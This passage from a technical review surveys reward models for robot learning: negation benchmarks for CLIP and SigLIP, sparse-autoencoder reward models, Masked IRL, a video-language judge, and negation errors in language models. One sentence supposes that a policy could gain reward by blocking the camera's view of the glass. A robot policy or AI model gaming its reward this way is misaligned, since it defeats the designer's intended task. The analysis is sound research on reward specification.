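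Alshehri and colleagues built FACTOR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model chooses between captions such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". The last column of the table gives the best fine-tuned version of CLIP for each test.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP, separate concepts | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2, separate concepts | Best fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR-Bench (chance 50%) | 58.3% | 85.5% | 65.0% | 90.7% | 73.2% |
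| NegBench questions, COCO (chance 25%) | 39.3% | 60.3% | 27.2% | 65.2% | 56.2% |
| NegBench questions, VOC2007 (chance 25%) | 38.7% | 73.3% | 27.1% | 87.2% | 59.6% |
| NegBench picture search | 48.0% | 50.8% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

The gains are large when a model chooses among captions but only about three points when it searches for pictures. Search is closer to what a reward does, but NegBench's search captions also describe objects that are present, so the logic has less to correct. The earlier finding that reversing the score outside the encoder ranked 88.7% of picture pairs correctly is more relevant to a simple reward such as "no cat".

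The method needs no training, and with stored concept vectors it adds about 4% to search time. Using a language model to split the sentences, instead of giving the method the correct split, lowered its FACTOR-Bench score by only 0.3 points.

It assumes that the encoder can detect each concept. Accuracy on FACTOR-Bench was 90.4% when CLIP detected both concepts well (AUC above 0.90) and 76.0% when it detected one of them poorly (AUC below 0.75). The experiments covered objects in photographs, and Alshehri and colleagues leave relations and the pairing of attributes with objects to future work. "The arm touches the glass" is a relation, so splitting off the "not" helps only if CLIP can detect contact. Since 1 − p is high whenever CLIP fails to detect something, a policy might also earn reward by blocking the camera's view of the glass.

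### Finding directions in preference data

A designer can also look for directions that already exist inside a model and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature. Two recent reward models use this idea to judge written answers.

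In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often each direction was active in preferred and in rejected answers. They kept the 128 directions most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. A small network then computes the reward from the projections of an answer's internal vector onto these 256 directions. The network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the other reward models they tried.

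They also ran the random control that is missing for ReCouPLe. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs ranked correctly.

| Directions | General safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| selected | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| random | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

The selected directions were better, but only by one to three points. As with the random concept directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the selected directions mean. A reward model that used the whole internal vector was slightly more accurate on the safety test (94.7%). But when it was used to choose training data for a language model, the language model scored 78.7% on the safety test, compared with 79.9% when SparseRM was used. Liu and colleagues attribute this to SparseRM performing better on answers unlike its training data, though the gap is small.

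SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced, computes the reward as a weighted sum of the active features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight. After training, GPT-4o describes each feature from the passages that activate it most. A designer can then use the descriptions to see why an answer scored well, and change a weight. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised rewards for safe answers to safety questions and hardly affected other rewards. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, against 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the pretrained autoencoder, so the learned features improved the score. Training the autoencoder took about a billion tokens of text. SparseRM avoided this step by using published autoencoders.

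Better scores don't prove that the feature labels are right. GPT-4o labelled one positive feature "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so using it may partly reward polite endings. Selecting features from preferences also doesn't remove causal confusion. If the preferred cube were always large and red, features for size and redness would be equally common in the preferred recordings. A designer could delete the redness feature only if the dictionary had one separate from size and its label were correct.

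### Letting a language model choose the features

A language model can also read the reason and decide which parts of the robot's state matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, a different group from the one behind ReCouPLe, applied this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. A robot arm hands over a mug, and its state consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and a laptop. GPT-4o reads an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises any change in the reward r:

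$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|$$

The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise in number j. With clear instructions, GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers, and 79% of those it marked were relevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", only 53% of the numbers it marked were relevant. This rose to 71% after GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrote the instruction.

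The penalty worked better than deleting the irrelevant numbers, because deletion makes every mistake in the mask permanent. A reward model that received the instruction only as a T5 vector needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. On a real robot arm, the masks reduced the loss from choosing the wrong trajectory by 45%, or by 59% when the researchers supplied perfect masks.

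For the cubes, a mask that kept size and dropped colour would address the confusion directly, but it requires a state that lists size and colour separately, and camera images don't do that. The mask also doesn't specify whether to approach or avoid an object. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" make the same parts of the state relevant, so the reward model still has to learn the difference from the demonstrations and a frozen T5 vector. For a new instruction, it depends on T5 to separate "close" from "away".

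### Letting a generative model judge the behaviour

The most direct way to avoid a sentence vector is to give a vision-language model the video and the instruction and ask for a score. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, which generates text from images and text, to rate whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Most robot datasets consist largely of successes, so the team created failed examples from successful ones. They either cut a video short or kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a recording of a pepper going into a pot became a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". Changing the instruction builds a version of the replacement test into the training data.

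Removing both kinds of artificial failure raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested in January 2026. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69. The researchers then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two new tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

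| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| person | 75% | 90% |

These results are much better than those of the plain CLIP cosine on a real arm. But a large model has to process a video for every attempt, and its training data is slow to produce. The designer also has to trust that the model connects the instruction to the right object. Robometer failed to do this, and Luo and colleagues concluded that fixing it would take training examples of the same action on a different object. Changing the instructions could supply such examples if the new instructions are close enough to the originals, such as ones that name the next drawer.

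Generative models also have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) negated questions about images, such as "Who did not write this book?", and offered two possible answers to each. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29.7 percentage points across 20 models. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of the negated questions.

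Newer models still make similar mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight language models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

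Yoon and colleagues traced the cause in several open models. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens other answers of the same type, such as "Paris". When the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to suppress it. Similarly, in CLIP the vector for "not" was too weak to outweigh the negated concept. The questions are odd, though, and some models may have responded as if the "not" were a mistake. The answers are also names, whereas judging robot behaviour means deciding whether something happened, so the rates may not apply there.

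NegVQA suggests that a designer could ask a model the question without the negation and handle the negation in code. Each negated question in NegVQA has the same two options as the original, with the correct one reversed. A program that asked Qwen2-VL-72B the original question and then picked the other option would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 73% when the model is asked the negated question directly. A designer could ask a judge whether the arm touched the glass and subtract the reward in code if the answer is yes. The reward would still depend on the judge detecting contact correctly.
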